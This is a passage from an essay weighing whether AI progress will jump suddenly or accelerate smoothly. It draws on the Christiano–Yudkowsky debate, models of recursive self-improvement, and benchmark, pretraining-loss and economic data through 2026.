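He replies that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for being useful in this sense. It favours traits that help individuals reproduce, while much of the benefit of science and shared knowledge goes to groups, and often only to later generations. A trait under selection tends to change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers will select systems for usefulness, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage should already be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This fits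 AI Impacts' finding that jumps were common in product features and absent from its few measures of overall value.

Christiano also thought that his explanation limited how much anyone could learn from the human case. Suppose that if intelligence were an ordinary, gradual technology, evolution would still have had a one-in-four chance of producing a sudden rise like ours. Seeing that rise can then raise the odds that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps by at most a factor of four. Someone who first gave that view a 10% chance would end at no more than about 31%.

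The limit depends on how plausible the explanation was initially. If it had only a one in a hundred chance of being true, the human case could favour a jump by a factor of up to a hundred. Yudkowsky thinks stories that explain away the few contrary examples often deserve low probabilities, and he considers this one an argument from ignorance. It gives a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but doesn't show that this difference will make AI's progress smooth.

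He also argues that because relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, a small change in design must be able to open many new domains at once. The same kind of brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could later design nuclear power plants. Whatever evolution selected for, such designs exist, and AI developers could come across one. Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability, and that modern training methods give AI broad but shallow skills that no animal has. But he sees no reason to expect those skills to be strong enough to double the world economy in four years yet too weak to produce something much stronger in that time.

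Human evolution is good evidence that a small change can have very wide effects. It is weaker evidence about how suddenly AI will have such effects, because it doesn't show how many useful systems developers could build along the way. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is improving things about as fast as they are, just as he thinks culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. At that point, he expects AI's impact to double in around a year, not weeks. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had ever been exactly as fast as evolution. Neither had data that could settle this.

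### Could developers miss something too?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that Christiano's reply about evolution works only if evolution missed a fairly easy route to culture and AI developers will not miss anything similar. He doubted both assumptions.

Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Ngo cited work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more valuable as animals copy one another more accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten individuals on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. If so, culture's usefulness rises steeply, and selecting for it wouldn't make the rise much gentler. Ngo gave this explanation a 40% probability. The explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection neglected culture because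 its benefits depend on several individuals, got 45%, and the possibility that culture requires other complex skills that had to evolve first got 15%. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each might spread suddenly once copying is accurate enough, while the total number of skills grows gradually.

Developers can overlook important ideas. Ngo's example was the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* exposed the limits of simple ones. This could matter more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing. An idea that would have brought a modest gain on old computers may bring a huge one if nobody thinks of it until much later.

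Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. They might instead train an AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that more useful skills emerge, as when GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to do many things by predicting text. The AI's usefulness could then jump as a side effect of training, as human culture may have jumped as a side effect of evolution.

Rohin Shah replied that Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to be clever, only to keep judging AI systems by how useful they are, whereas evolution never selected for usefulness. Shah compared the human case to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but not their ability in physics, which they had been working on all along.

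Shah's answer works best if developers test and release systems often, because they can then choose the more useful of two systems even if they trained neither to be useful. It works less well for a single training run far larger than any before it, since nobody can judge the result until it exists. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and noted that even Christiano's version of takeoff is much faster than most people expect.

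### When AI improves AI

Christiano gave the same kind of answer to the argument that AI will rapidly improve itself, saying that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean a month, and that the behaviour of a feedback loop can change completely at a threshold, as it does in a nuclear chain reaction.

Such a change in the growth rate would produce a jump only if progress became extremely fast between two releases. To release a model ten years ahead of trend just three months after the last one, developers would have to make more than ten years of progress in those three months, which is about forty times the old speed.

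Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let more artificial researchers run on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. But a million researchers working at once may not get a million times as much done as one, because some work has to wait for earlier results. Researchers have been trying to estimate the numbers that determine whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out.

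In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of intellectual work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Human investment alone could provide that increase in about eight years. A fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research, gave five years. When he varied the uncertain inputs, including how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, the median fell to about three years, with one result in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. He expected AI to be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work less than a year after it could automate all of it.

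Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously with research effort, so we can't use his model to judge whether a jump is likely. It does show that takeoff could be very fast without one. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope may be continuous but the descent is still terrifying.

More recent work uses data from AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In a simplified form of their model, this happens if

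return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The economists measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their scale, the last term is about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

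Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, based on how much code its staff were producing. A doubling over the same 16 points would be a little over 4% per point.

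These are averages, however, and the latest data points are probably more informative than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A loop that was too weak over the past year and a half could therefore become strong enough without any sudden change in the technology.

It could also weaken again. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers make one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training would still need about half as much computing power as before, because the other process hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it is limited by whatever AI cannot yet improve. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also limit progress.

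In a July 2026 note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) called the estimates "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The start of one might not be obvious, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is above one when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number can rise above one before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below one. Forecasters who watch only the speed of progress could therefore miss the change or wrongly conclude that it has happened.

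## Has AI progress jumped so far?

AI Impacts intended its historical rate of jumps as a baseline, which evidence about AI itself could raise or lower. The clearest reason to raise it would be a jump of ten or more years' worth of progress in an ability that AI researchers were already trying to improve. The group looked for such a jump in chess and image recognition and found none.

For chess, it used the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. That list leaves out AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, never released. In 2017, after a few hours of practice against itself, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, and drew the rest. That result corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 points a year for decades, so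 the lead was worth about two years of progress, or less if the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, as critics complained.

AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, also failed the test, which required it to be ten years ahead of the previous trend. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. At the previous year's pace, that cut would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years early. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, and AlexNet was less than ten years early on both. No network could have passed on the plain error rate, because being ten years early would have meant cutting the error by 26.4 percentage points when only 25.8 were left. The trend also rests on just two competitions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

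Whether AI progress jumped in Go is more disputed. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. In DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, even after giving it a head start of four stones, each worth about one amateur rank. Go programs had improved by roughly a rank a year around 2010 and more slowly after that, so AlphaGo was probably at least four years of progress at once, and more at the slower pace.

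Yudkowsky cited this break in the trend against Christiano. DeepMind brought a large team and Google's computers to a field of hobbyists and small research groups. If Christiano is right about the effect of spending, jumps like this should be rarer in language models, where companies have spent far more.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

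*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether progress sped up around that time, using four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to only the early data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. A curve flexible enough to fit any past data therefore scores well only if it also predicts later models' results.

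Three of the four measures had sped up. Two separate straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which is both a jump and faster growth. For any single measure, however, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data about as well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration.

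The jump was also small by AI Impacts' standards. Epoch AI found that its index rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model released in June 2024, scores 130 by definition. Three months later, o1-mini scored about 136.6. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.1 years, so o1-mini came a little under a year early. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, about 1.6 years early when also measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

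A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

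The frontier also combines the records of several companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 under a pseudonym, separates them and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people attributed the second speed-up to AI helping with Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training in reasoning reached Anthropic later. Because the two doublings happened at different companies, they did not make the frontier four times as fast.

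Another pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the company's large Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep, fit the data quite well. METR had rejected a jump alone. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell a jump from a bend or a mixture of the two.

### The fall in pretraining loss

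A sharper change appeared in 2026 in pretraining loss, a measure that AI companies had rarely made public. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next in a text. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.8 to about 45%.

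Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), uses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

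These figures allow a rough calculation, which is neither METR's nor AI Impacts' own, of how far OpenAI had moved ahead of its trend by November:

- fall in loss over nine months: 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117
- the same fall at the old rate: 0.117 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 5.3 years
- years ahead of trend: 5.3 − 0.75 ≈ 4.6

So OpenAI's lead over the old trend was less than half the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The lead would be 2.3 years if the speed-up were four times instead of seven, and 6.8 years if it were ten times. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, it will be ten years ahead of the old trend about 1.6 years after the bend, in the autumn of 2027.

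Even a gain of 4.6 years might not be a jump, because it is spread over several models and AI Impacts compares each advance with the one before. If four models contributed equally, each came little more than a year early. Once the new trend had a third point, AI Impacts would also usually measure progress against the faster rate. By its definitions, the fall in loss looks much more like a change in the growth rate than a jump.

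The old trend covers only about four years and was nearly flat, so a modest improvement equals many years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, so part of the fall in loss in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

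gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for such a pattern. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and used computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw is not certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the slow years before 2026 are a poor baseline, and much of the apparent lead is OpenAI catching up.

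Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat, so Anthropic would have had less to catch up on.

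But catching up may not be the full explanation. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the latest of these, from November, has a much lower loss than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and is much more capable.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI's sample is small and consists of code, and recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 models that anyone can download, using samples of code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The choice of sample made little difference. This counts against the worry about code, though it can't rule out a problem with OpenAI's own data.

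### When loss and ability diverge

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break in 2026, though one would expect AI's abilities to have sped up if pretraining has improved so much. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces figures that Anthropic published with its loss curve. They show how far loss and capability scores can diverge. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

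| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, yet both reasoning models score higher. Pretraining loss depends only on the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

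METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. A model that makes better use of extra reasoning can score higher without predicting text any better. Among the open models that Ivanov studied, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half the best models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year.

The loss alone did not show the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, nor did the capability indexes alone show the bend in 2026. Because different measures show different changes, it is easy to find a jump by choosing the measure afterwards. AI Impacts had the same problem when it chose its historical cases.

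### Paid work and the wider economy

Measures closer to what people want from AI have changed at very different speeds. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

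The index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, but there is no earlier trend to compare this with, so it is unclear whether the rise was a jump. When a score starts near zero, even a small gain in percentage points is a large relative increase. If the index had started at 0.5%, the same final score would have been an eightyfold rise.

Percentages can also make steady improvement look sudden, as they do for tasks with many steps. Epoch AI built its mathematics index with a standard statistical model of test results, in which the chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. An AI system that gains the same amount of ability every year might have a 2% chance of getting a question right in the first year, then 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% in the following years.

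Measured in percentage points, the step from 21% to 41.3% in the freelance results is more than half of the total rise from 2.5%. If the same curve is used to convert the percentages to ability, the step is less than a third of the rise. A client who wants finished projects will care about the percentage, but a forecaster looking for a sudden jump in the technology itself has reason to prefer the ability scale. AI progress has no natural unit like the metres and kilometres per hour used in the historical cases, so the size of a jump depends on the choice of scale as well as on the trend line.

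The economy as a whole shows little sign of a jump. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". These effects are far smaller than the growth of about 19% a year in Christiano's slow takeoff. But companies may take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so these figures are better evidence of AI's effects so far than of its abilities.

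### Surprises and worn-out tests

AI progress has nevertheless surprised forecasters. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. For example, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

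Progress can outpace a forecast without a jump if the forecaster underestimated the existing trend. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was $100 billion by July. The forecast was off by a little over five months, which is a large error for such a recent forecast but far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

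A famous first does not by itself show that progress jumped. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. AI Impacts would not count this as a jump, because it only shows AI doing something for the first time. Measuring a jump would require a record of the difficulty of the problems AI had solved before.

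Good records of AI progress are becoming harder to keep. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's task lengths to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the lengths themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that affects all models equally would not create or hide a jump, but one that grows with task difficulty could.

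Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If models already score 94% on a test, the next model can gain at most six points, however much better it is. Most of the older tests would therefore barely show a jump far above the trend.
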